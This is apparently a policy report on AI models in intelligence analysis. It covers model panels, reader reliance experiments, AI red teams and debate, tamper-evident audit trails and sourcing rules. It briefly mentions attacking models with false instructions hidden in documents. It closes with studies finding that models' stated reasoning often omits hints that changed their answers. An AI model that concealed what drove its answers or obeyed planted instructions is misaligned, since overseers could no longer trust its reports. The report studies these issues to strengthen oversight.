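Adding a model helps most when it is accurate and its mistakes differ from those of the other models. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. Suppose two models put the chance of a missile test at 60% and 90%, and the test happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625, and the difference of 0.0225 is the variance of the two forecasts. If both models had given the same forecast, averaging would not have reduced the error.

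*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of AI forecasts on 113 questions about world events, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. The researchers tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 worsened its score the most because Grok 4's forecasts differed more from the others, even though Grok 4 was only third best alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were largely interchangeable. The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, chose and scored the best combination on the same 113 questions, so the reported gains are probably too high.

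Weaker models can add variety too. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models also made more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

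A panel doesn't necessarily beat its best member, either. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which had models rank new business ventures by their prospects, a combination of the top three models did worse than the best one alone. SynthAVE's panel, however, outperformed every individual model, and the best model is much easier to identify after the answers are known. An agency with good records of how models perform on one type of question should probably give the best model's answer the most weight and use the others to detect problems.

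### How people respond to several advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran the most direct experiment on the number of AI advisers. In its main part, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered alone, then read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, each exactly 70% accurate, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

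Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Participants' responses depended heavily on whether the advisers agreed. The table shows the two reliance rates from the earlier discussion of over-reliance for the three-adviser groups, in cases where a participant's first answer conflicted with the majority of the panel.

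| Task | Switched to correct advice, panel unanimous | Switched to correct advice, panel split 2–1 | Kept correct answer against wrong advice, panel unanimous | Kept correct answer against wrong advice, panel split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity made people follow the panel more, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, people abandoned four in five of their correct answers when all three advisers were wrong. This deference was often reasonable, since unanimous panels were usually right in this experiment. It would do much more harm if unanimous panels were often wrong.

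Tsuchiya and Baba present dissent as a useful check on conformity and recommend showing minority views, but their results with five advisers are less encouraging. On the reoffending task, a single dissenting adviser mostly caused participants to reject good advice. They switched to a correct majority 35% of the time, down from 68% when all five advisers agreed, and were no better at resisting a wrong majority. With a 3–2 split, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones on any task. The splits arose naturally, so they probably fell on harder cases, which may explain part of these differences.

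In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, each team saw answers from two AIs built on language models. Teams switched to the AIs' answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs differed, even if one was right. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Decisions based on the AIs' stated confidence were right only 52.3% of the time, so it was little help in choosing between them. Teams' success at choosing the right AI when the two disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament, but they received quick feedback, which ministers seldom get.

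The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests more cleanly whether agreement persuades people when it shouldn't. Its 240 participants judged whether cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car separately from its photographs, from its written specifications and from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial ones. The researchers selected cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial ones agreed, so agreement didn't make it more likely to be right.

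Participants treated agreement among the partial verdicts as evidence anyway. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them, rather than only the combined verdict, raised the rate of following correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the rate of overriding wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the partial verdicts disagreed, showing them barely changed either rate. People followed correct advice 69.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% without them, and overrode wrong advice 46.7% of the time, compared with 46.2%.

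The agreement display still improved accuracy by 3.8 points, because the advice was usually right. If its effects on behaviour stayed the same, it would reduce accuracy when the advice was right less than about 58% of the time. When the advice was right 75% of the time, the display led people to accept about 3 more wrong verdicts and reject about 7 fewer correct ones in every 100 cases. A commander would be better off without it if acting on a false report were more than about twice as harmful as ignoring a true one.

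This experiment applies only partly to model panels. Its partial verdicts came from one model looking at different data, while a panel uses different models that often look at the same data. Agreement between models is some evidence, even when they share many errors, so a reader should move somewhat toward a unanimous panel's view. People probably also count a panel's agreeing verdicts without asking whether they are independent. The finding that disagreement had no effect is less likely to apply, because participants always had a combined verdict to fall back on. In the other two studies, which showed no overall verdict, people followed the advice less when the advisers disagreed. If a panel displays a prominent summary, readers could accept it and ignore the disagreement beneath it, as in the car study.

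### Choosing the agreeable model

Showing several answers lets readers pick the one they like best. If three independent models are each right 80% of the time, at least one will be wrong on 49% of questions, and with five models this rises to 67%. Variety among models makes their agreement more informative, but it also makes it easier to find one that supports a mistaken view.

This effect was strong among the quiz teams. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI had given the same wrong answer, the team failed to take the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time, even though the two AIs' answers were side by side on the screen. The failure rate across the whole tournament was 3.9%.

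People sometimes prefer an adviser who disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read three AI advisers' answers to everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. Asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose one that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). When they considered giving the advisers new tasks, their preferences shifted toward the adviser that matched both their values and their decision. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may not have thought the recommendation went against their own view. Moral dilemmas also have no hidden fact to get wrong, whereas a minister comparing two accounts of a ship's cargo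 has to decide which one to believe.

To make it harder to use a panel selectively, an agency can fix the list of models before anyone asks the question and keep every answer in the product's audit trail. It can also hide the models' names at first. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that shows two models' answers and names the models only after the user has reacted to individual messages or voted for one model. In an intelligence product, this would stop a reader from dismissing an answer because of the company behind it. The names should still be available afterwards so that readers can discount agreement between models from the same family.

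### Making disagreement useful

A report that two models answered yes and one answered no gives a minister very little to act on. A better report would explain what the answers depend on: "Two models treat the second manifest as a correction, and one treats it as a forgery. The port's loading record would settle which it is." The minister would then have a reason to delay and a specific question to send back. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* proposes something similar, because its explanations covered only the photographs or only the specifications and did not address why the two verdicts conflicted.

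Some evidence supports explanations that readers can check. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites an experiment by Reingold and colleagues in which adding each model's reasons to a simple notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance. It is safer for an analyst to quote the passage on which the models diverge than to print a persuasive explanation from each model.

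Readers also need to know how often the models have been right when they agreed. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing models on a small set of questions with trusted answers to find the mistakes they share. As with a single model's probability, an agency could print the record beside the panel, for example "these three models agreed on 50 earlier questions of this kind and were right on 43". This is much easier to use than a correlation, and it already takes account of shared errors. But it doesn't show how reliable the models' agreement would be when they face a kind of deception that none of the 50 questions involved.

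*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't persuade anyone. Readers who learned this rule would probably take a missing panel as a sign that the models agreed. The agency would have to tell them that it runs panels for its own checks and that a panel's absence from a product is not evidence about the conclusion.

A panel may be most useful before the product reaches a decision-maker. Suppose an agency sends every split answer to a human specialist and lets unanimous answers through. With the three models that share an answer half the time, specialists would have to examine 24% of questions, and unchecked wrong answers would fall from 20% of all questions with a single model to 10.4%. The panel would remove about half the unchecked errors, even though its unanimous answers deserve little more trust than a single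 model's. For reports that could lead to the use of force, 10.4% is still far too high, so specialists would need to check the unanimous answers as well.

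## AI red teams required to argue against the analysis

A model panel exposes a mistake only if at least one of its models avoids it. An AI red team might do better because its job is to argue against the analysis, so it has to look for weaknesses even in a conclusion it would have reached itself.

In AI, "red teaming" can also mean that developers or outside testers attack a system to find its faults, for instance by hiding false instructions in a document it will read. These tests help an agency choose a model and protect it, but they don't examine any particular conclusion, so a model that passes them all could still misread a ship's manifest.

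### The human record

Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* requires the Director of National Intelligence to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out, "as appropriate", alternative analysis ("commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis'") of the information and conclusions in their products. The law also asks officials who review finished products to check whether those products include alternative analyses "where appropriate".

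Section 1017 requires a process but doesn't specify which products it must cover or define when a red team is appropriate. It also doesn't prevent authors from reviewing their own work or require anyone to show the reader the result. An agency could probably comply by commissioning a few studies a year, and a report like the one on the Chinese ship could still go out unchallenged.

Israel has more experience with official devil's advocates than most countries. Its military intelligence service set up an office for them after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, which its analysts had judged unlikely. The office is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". In 2006 it argued that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles, but naval intelligence disagreed. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, a missile then hit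 an Israeli naval vessel off Lebanon while its anti-missile system was switched off, killing four people.

The office also challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a Channel 12 report that the office's head did so four times in the weeks before October 7, 2023. The officer sent two notes, dated September 21 and 26, to decision-makers across the military and the government, gave a speech at an annual strategic assessment, and spoke at a debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

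The officer gave this account in a letter about two months after the attack, and recalled predicting a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. That was a good reason to doubt the prevailing view, but commanders still couldn't tell from it where or how Hamas would strike. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* adds that staff passed around single-source reports without context, which were not enough for a persuasive case for action. It cites a former head of the office, who holds that strategic warning needs analysis of all the sources. An AI red team that sees only the finished draft would have the same difficulty.

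People remember these two cases because the office was right. An office that must always object will sometimes object to a false conclusion, so its value also depends on how often it attacked conclusions that proved true. No public record of that number seems to exist.

The Dutch defence intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* is an account by Claver, who currently holds the post. A small team with full access to information reports directly to the service's director. At first it reviewed dozens of finished products a year and discussed its findings with the analysts responsible. Later it also assessed how much the service relied on foreign allies and designed a system linking budgets to intelligence needs. Some departments then began to see the team as a tool of management.

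Claver warns of "contrarian fatigue", in which colleagues tire of constant objections. A model doesn't get tired of objecting or worry about promotion, but its readers can still tire of its objections. Claver believes the office has improved Dutch intelligence, though the account doesn't compare products the team reviewed with products it didn't. The team now also examines data, models and algorithms, because Claver thinks reviewing written assessments isn't enough to judge automated systems.

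### Whether an objection has to be sincere

People respond differently to a devil's advocate and to someone who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in 2001, the design of which is described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each favoured a low amount. They read arguments attributed to other members of their group, which the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a high amount. That member's arguments were identical for all participants in these groups, but the researchers told some that the member believed them and others that the member had been asked to play devil's advocate.

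Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. The apparently sincere dissenter prompted more varied thinking. In a follow-up, Nemeth and colleagues varied what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, but the sincere dissenter still led to better results than any version of the role. Another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, found that real disagreement within a group did more than an appointed devil's advocate to stop members from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

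Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A role-player has no position to defend or give up, so the discussion feels like an exercise. Nemeth prefers a long written memo making the opposing case, which is closer to what an AI red team would produce.

The finding could apply even more strongly to AI red teams than to people. A reader who knows that a model must object to everything can dismiss each objection as routine. But part of the problem with human advocates is that they argue poorly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for views they didn't hold and made superficial or unpersuasive points. A model can argue for an assigned position fluently and at length.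 If a model also wrote the analysis, neither side of the dispute has a sincere human author.

Nemeth's experiments can't settle this because every adviser in them was presented as human. They also measured people's thinking and ideas, which may not predict whether a minister reaches the right conclusion about a ship. An agency could test the question directly by showing officials the same objection under different labels, such as "a model assigned to object" and "a model that reached a different conclusion".

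An agency can ask the red-team model for its own answer before telling it to object. The reader should know if the model disagreed from the start. If it agreed, the agency could write in its product, "We assigned this model to object. When we asked it beforehand, it also judged that the ship was carrying weapons parts." This label might make some objections less persuasive, but it would help the reader decide how much weight to give them.

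### How an AI red team would work

An agency could run the review in six steps:

1. The analyst states each key judgment as a claim that could prove false, such as "this ship is carrying centrifuge parts".
2. A separate model, preferably from another developer, receives the question and the same source documents. It gives its own answer before seeing the draft.
3. The model then reads the draft and writes the strongest case against it. It has to name the weakest important assumption, the best rival explanation and the evidence that would help decide between them.
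4. Software checks that every passage the model quotes appears in the sources.
5. The analyst responsible for the product answers in writing, by changing the judgment, explaining why the objection fails or admitting that the evidence can't settle it.
6. The agency publishes a short version of the objection and the answer beside the judgment.

In a hypothetical case about a ship's cargo, the red team's objection might read: "The judgment assumes that 'rotor assemblies' on the manifest means centrifuge rotors. They could be pump parts, which this buyer has ordered twice before. The exporter's packing list would show which." The analyst might answer: "We have asked for the packing list and lowered the likelihood to 'roughly even chance' until it arrives." A commander can read both in half a minute and learn that one document could reverse the conclusion.

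A red-team model needs access to the source documents. In the real ship case, a model that had read only the report might have raised only general doubts about single sources. With the manifest and the intercepts, it could have compared the claim about the cargo with the evidence for it. Secrecy rules make this access difficult, because the red-team model needs clearance for everything the first model saw.

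A person should write the answer to the red team's objection. If a model wrote it, the analyst could attach an objection and a polished rebuttal without reading either. The exchange is more likely to reach the decision-maker if it appears beside the judgment than if it appears in an appendix. Even if a briefer leaves it out, the review can still help if it led the analyst to correct the judgment.

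### Debate and lists of evidence

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side would usually win. A red team, by contrast, argues only one side, and the responsible analyst replies.

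Early experiments suggest that the exchange between the two sides matters. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading a single round of arguments for opposing answers didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text more accurately. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used longer debates between human debaters who could quote from a story that the judges couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be defending the wrong answer.

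Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change by 4% to 10% compared with a single AI adviser.

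Ministers are in a similar position to the judges in the story experiments, because they seldom see the raw intelligence and depend on what others quote from it. But the judges' story was always authentic, while a debater in an intelligence dispute could quote accurately from a forged manifest.

The comparison with a single adviser also favors debate, because Michael and colleagues assigned their adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. An agency wouldn't use a model that was wrong so often. If its model were right 93% of the time on a type of question, a minister who reached the right answer 88% of the time with the help of debates would do better to accept the model's answer. Giving both sides equal space can also make a strong conclusion look evenly contested. A red team's objection is less likely to have this effect if the product shows the original judgment, its likelihood and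 the model's past record beside the objection.

Other tools list the evidence for and against each explanation without recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller called this "evaluative AI" in 2023. In a 2024 test of one version by Le, Miller and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than when it made a recommendation, though under-reliance rose slightly. In an experiment on checking factual claims, Si and colleagues (2024) had a model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance compared with a one-sided explanation, but worked no better than showing people search results.

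Small Wars Journal (2026) published a proposal for a military AI partner that would combine dissent with a list of evidence. The proposal draws on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The method has a disappointing record. In Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), analysts who had just learned it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Software could apply the method more consistently than people, but this wouldn't guarantee better judgments about what the evidence means.

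Lists of evidence are probably most useful while an analyst is still forming a view. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) goes further, with an AI that builds on the user's own reasoning so the user doesn't have to make sense of a separate AI opinion. If the user starts from a mistake, though, this approach might leave it in place. A finished product needs a clear judgment, which a red team can challenge without removing.

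### Experiments with counter-arguments

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the best evidence on printed objections. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant answered 30 problems, first alone and then again after seeing a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

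Doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write one or two reasons why each possible answer might be wrong, and showed them to one group of participants, but only when a participant's trust was high. In cases where trust was high and the participant had first disagreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by 19% to 36%, so participants weren't just rejecting more advice, good and bad alike.

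Counter-explanations helped less when participants saw them on every problem. With an AI that overstated its confidence, participants whose trust was high did worse than those who saw no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading objections closely if they always appear. This is a serious problem for a rule that would attach an objection to every intelligence product.

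When trust was high on the science questions, a forced ten-second pause with no argument also reduced over-reliance. Some of the benefit of a counter-explanation may therefore come from slowing people down. The groups were small, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each condition, and participants got immediate feedback, as the quiz teams did. An agency also couldn't easily time its interventions to moments of high trust, because the researchers relied on participants to report their trust, and attempts to infer it from behaviour weren't accurate enough.

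A doctoral dissertation tested adversarial questioning on military cyber-intelligence tasks with 156 participants, alongside one aid for generating alternative scenarios and another for reasoning about probabilities. Adversarial questioning did best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over a group with no aid, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. The gain was 1.3 standard deviations, which is unusually large for an aid of this kind, so other researchers should try to replicate it before agencies count on a similar improvement. Questions make people do some of the reasoning themselves, which a finished objection may not do.

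Groups can benefit too, though it is hard to tell how much devil's advocacy contributes. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose between job candidates. Each member had some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. A model that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and played devil's advocate raised the share of groups agreeing on the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%. The model had no access to the right answer, so it must have improved how the groups used their own information. But it provided all three forms of help together, and encouraging quiet members could easily explain much of the gain, since the task depended on sharing information.

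What a red team argues against may also matter. Chiang and colleagues (2024) had groups judge the risk that defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI system. They added a model that argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view. The version that challenged the recommendation showed promise in making the groups rely on the AI system more appropriately. An AI red team should likewise challenge the analysis itself, regardless of what the group thinks.

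Objections from a model can also make it easier for junior staff to speak up. A junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said of the AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another participant thought the tool wasn't worth the extra mental effort if the outcome stayed the same. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions, while too much overloads the group and makes people stop using the tool. No experiment has established how much is too much for a team of analysts.

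### Strong objections to true conclusions

A model can write a plausible objection to almost anything. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, GPT-4o gave reasons against correct answers as well as wrong ones. That a model objects to an analysis is therefore no evidence that the analysis is wrong, and a strong objection is evidence only if wrong analyses get stronger objections than right ones.

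Suppose that 80 of 100 analyses are right, and that readers sort the red team's objections into serious and minor. The table compares two imaginary red teams that each raise a serious objection to 15 of the 20 wrong analyses.

| | Selective red team | Red team that is equally persuasive against everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right analyses that get a serious objection | 16 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Chance that an analysis is wrong after a serious objection | 48% | 20% |
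| Chance that an analysis is wrong after a minor objection | 7% | 20% |

The selective red team is very useful, because a serious objection from it more than doubles the chance that the analysis is wrong. But about half of the analyses it seriously challenges are right, so a decision-maker who rejected them all would avoid 15 errors and lose 16 correct analyses. A serious objection is a reason to get the packing list or call a specialist, but it is seldom enough to reject the conclusion. The other red team's objections don't help the reader judge whether the analysis is right, although any one of them might look impressive.

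Human red teams have misled governments. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces. Anne Cahn's *Killing Detente* (1998) describes how the panel exaggerated the threat. When the panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist anyway. A model told to find the best rival explanation could argue the same way whenever evidence is missing. Requiring it to name evidence that would count against its explanation should help.

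A decision-maker can also hear a strong objection and still act. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, a small red team reviewed the evidence that he was there. According to Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012), its estimates of the probability went as low as 40%, well below those of the analysts leading the search. President Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. The red team hadn't necessarily made a mistake, since a 40% chance can easily come true, but a president who acted only on conclusions that survived every challenge would not have ordered the raid.

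### Whether to make the review compulsory

The main argument for a mandate is that people skip voluntary reviews when they most need them. An analyst who is sure of a conclusion sees little reason to ask for objections, and a commander in a hurry may not want any. The words "as appropriate" in the 2004 law allow both to skip the review. Lack of time is also no longer a good excuse, since a model may do in a few minutes a review that once took a team of specialists several days.

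Requiring a red team for every product could quickly become a formality, because objections, like the alternative explanations analysts write under ICD 203, are easy to mass-produce. A model could write "the source may be unreliable" about every product, and analysts could learn to paste in "we considered this and remain confident". An agency can check for this by taking old products with known outcomes, inserting errors into some copies, and counting how often the red team finds them. It should also count serious objections to the sound copies. Together, the two counts would show whether the red team can tell flawed analysis from sound analysis or argues persuasively against both.

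The experiments support a narrower mandate. Objections helped most when they appeared selectively and readers trusted the AI highly. An agency could therefore require a red team for reports that may lead to the use of force and for key judgments that a model drafted and rated as highly probable. Routine summaries could go without one, but the agency would still need to review other products occasionally, because a mistaken summary can become the basis of a later judgment.

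A model from another developer may share the first model's blind spots, for the same reasons that model panels make correlated errors. A red team's one advantage over a panel is that it can name an assumption without doubting it. If both models take a forged manifest for a real one, a panel will report agreement, but a red team could still write that the whole judgment depends on the manifest being genuine, which might prompt someone at the port to check. If the error lies in an assumption that neither model identifies, the review will miss it and may leave readers more confident than before. A product should therefore describe a conclusion as having "passed" an AI red team only if it also gives the red team's record of finding errors.

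Delay is a weaker objection than it used to be, at least for the model's part of the work. Preparations to intercept the Chinese ship lasted long enough for aircraft to take off, so there was time for an automated review. People take longer to answer, and in some emergencies even a few minutes are too many. If a missile may be in flight, the warning should go out at once, clearly labeled as not yet challenged, and the review should follow while commanders can still change their response.

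Someone has to be able to waive the review, but neither the author nor the commander who wants to act on the report is a good choice. The author is usually the person least able to see the problem, and the commander has a reason to avoid objections. A duty officer outside both chains of command could decide, giving a written reason and setting a time limit after which the review must take place. The report should disclose the waiver and name the office that granted it. The agency can then compare the number of waivers with the number of reviews to see whether most reports that could lead to the use of force go out under a waiver.

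## Audit trails of inputs

A red team can challenge a source only if the team knows the analysis relied on it. An audit trail, which records how people and models produced an analysis, supplies this information.

### What a complete trail contains

Suppose an analyst asks a model what a ship is carrying. Software searches the agency's files and passes some of the results to the model, along with the analyst's question and standing instructions about how to answer. The model writes a draft, which people edit and approve. A complete trail covers every step:

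| What the trail records | Why a reviewer might need it |
|---|---|
| Every document the search returned, including those nobody used | One of the unused documents may contradict the judgment |
| Each document's version, date and reliability rating | The originator may have corrected or withdrawn a report after the model read it |
| The standing instructions and every prompt | The wording may have biased the answer, or the analyst may have kept asking until the model gave the desired one |
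| The model's name and exact version | If one version has a fault, the agency can find every product that used it |
| Sampling settings, which control the randomness in the model's output | Anyone repeating the question needs the same settings |
| Intermediate drafts | A doubt in the first draft may have disappeared by the third |
| Human edits and sign-off, with names and times | The reviewer knows whom to ask, and whether the approver had time to read the product |

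Documents that never reached the model are the hardest for an audit trail to cover. A search might find 200 documents and pass only the top 10 to the model. The trail can list the other 190, but not a document that the search missed. If the trail also includes the search terms and the date, a reviewer can search again with better terms.

Software should collect all this automatically, because analysts in a hurry will forget. The record also has to stay attached when someone copies the text into another document. In the Chinese ship incident, a log kept only in the chatbot would not have helped the people who read the report.

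### Making later changes visible

After a failure, the people with the most to lose may be able to edit the log. Cryptographic hashes can expose such edits. A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code.

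Software links the entries in a log by putting the code of each entry into the next one. Suppose entry 1 is the analyst's prompt, entry 2 is the model's answer and entry 3 is the analyst's edit. If someone later rewrites the prompt, the code of entry 1 will no longer match the copy in entry 2. The forger could correct that copy, but this would change the code of entry 2, so it would no longer match the copy in entry 3, and so on to the end of the log.

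A forger who controls the whole log could still recalculate every code. To detect this, the agency can send the latest code to another office every hour. A rewritten log would produce a different code from the one that office holds. The other office doesn't need clearance for the log, because nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code.

Hashes show whether an entry has changed since the software logged it, but not whether it was true when logged. An analyst who used an unlogged chatbot would also leave no gap in the chain.

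### What the sourcing rules already require

US agencies already keep part of this record under ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version, dated January 22, 2015, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote must name the originator and give the date and an identifier that lets readers find the source. Analysts must also describe anything about a source that affects how far to trust it. The directive strongly encourages a short summary of which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

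ICD 206 also directs analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources and forbids them to add references solely to show how widely they searched. These rules keep products readable, but they hide from readers which documents the analyst passed over. In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without its sources and reissue it with them up to 30 days later, by which time a commander may have acted on the unsourced version.

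A newer standard for open-source and commercial information, ICS 206-01, took effect in December 2024. Federal News Network reported that it covers the citation of generative AI systems. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must cite an AI tool as a source, in enough detail for readers to judge its output. When a company resells data, the citation should also identify the original owner and any changes to the data.

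In January 2025, ODNI issued a broader directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which requires agencies to keep data traceable from AI inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Agencies must also register their models and tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Analysts may turn to free public chatbots when the official tool is slow, but most of the directive does not apply to these chatbots if agencies use them lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else.

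ICD 206 assumes that an analyst can name the source of each important statement. That may not be possible when a model states something it learned during training, such as that a certain factory makes pumps. Training turns enormous amounts of text into numerical settings, and the model can't reliably identify which text a particular fact came from. If an analyst asks for a source, the model can search for a page that agrees with what it already wrote. The page may be good evidence, but the statement didn't come from it, so the audit trail should show that the citation was added afterwards.

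Under the directive, analysts should cite "the most original source", but its definition of a source is broad enough to include an AI summary. Once an agency stores these summaries beside ordinary reports, the next analyst may cite one without opening the documents behind it, and any caveat the summary left out is lost.

### Three citations, one source

AI summaries can also make a single source look like several. Imagine a draft which states that three reports place centrifuge rotors on a ship. It has three endnotes:

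| Citation | What it appears to be | What the trail shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cable from a naval attaché | One informer at the port claimed to have seen a label on a crate |
| 2 | A report from an allied intelligence service | The ally rewrote the attaché's cable, which the United States had shared two days earlier |
| 3 | A shipping assessment in the agency's database | A model wrote it from the first two documents |

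All three documents exist, and all three support the sentence. Someone who checked the citations one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Suppose that 1 in 100 ships on this route carries rotors, and that a report like the informer's is ten times as likely when a ship has them as when it doesn't. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 1,000, from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. One report would multiply them by 10, giving a probability of only 9%.

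Human analysts call this problem circular reporting, and it is much older than AI. Models make it harder to notice because they reword what they summarise, which removes the repeated phrases that might reveal a copy. They can also produce summaries far faster than people.

To expose circular reporting, the trail needs to record which documents each document came from. Software can then trace each citation back to its original source and print a result such as "three citations, one original source" beside the judgment. This won't work if an ally refuses to identify its informer. In that case, the product should warn that the ally's report may come from the same person as another cited report, and the analyst shouldn't count it as independent support.

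### Why a record of inputs doesn't explain the reasoning

An audit trail shows what went into a model, but not why the model reached its conclusion. An agency could ask the model to explain its conclusion, or save the "thinking" text that many models write before they answer. The explanation and the thinking text are both worth keeping, but neither is a reliable account of what produced the answer.

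To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually give it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the influence of such hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

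In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Their rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% when the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, which is worrying for analysis written for someone with a known opinion. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An agency that saved only the answers would lose much of the evidence. These rates are approximate, since three methods of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

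Models' explanations still contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had one model predict how a second would behave in related cases. Reading the second model's explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions for the best-performing models. An investigator can reasonably treat an explanation as a lead, but not as a record of what happened.

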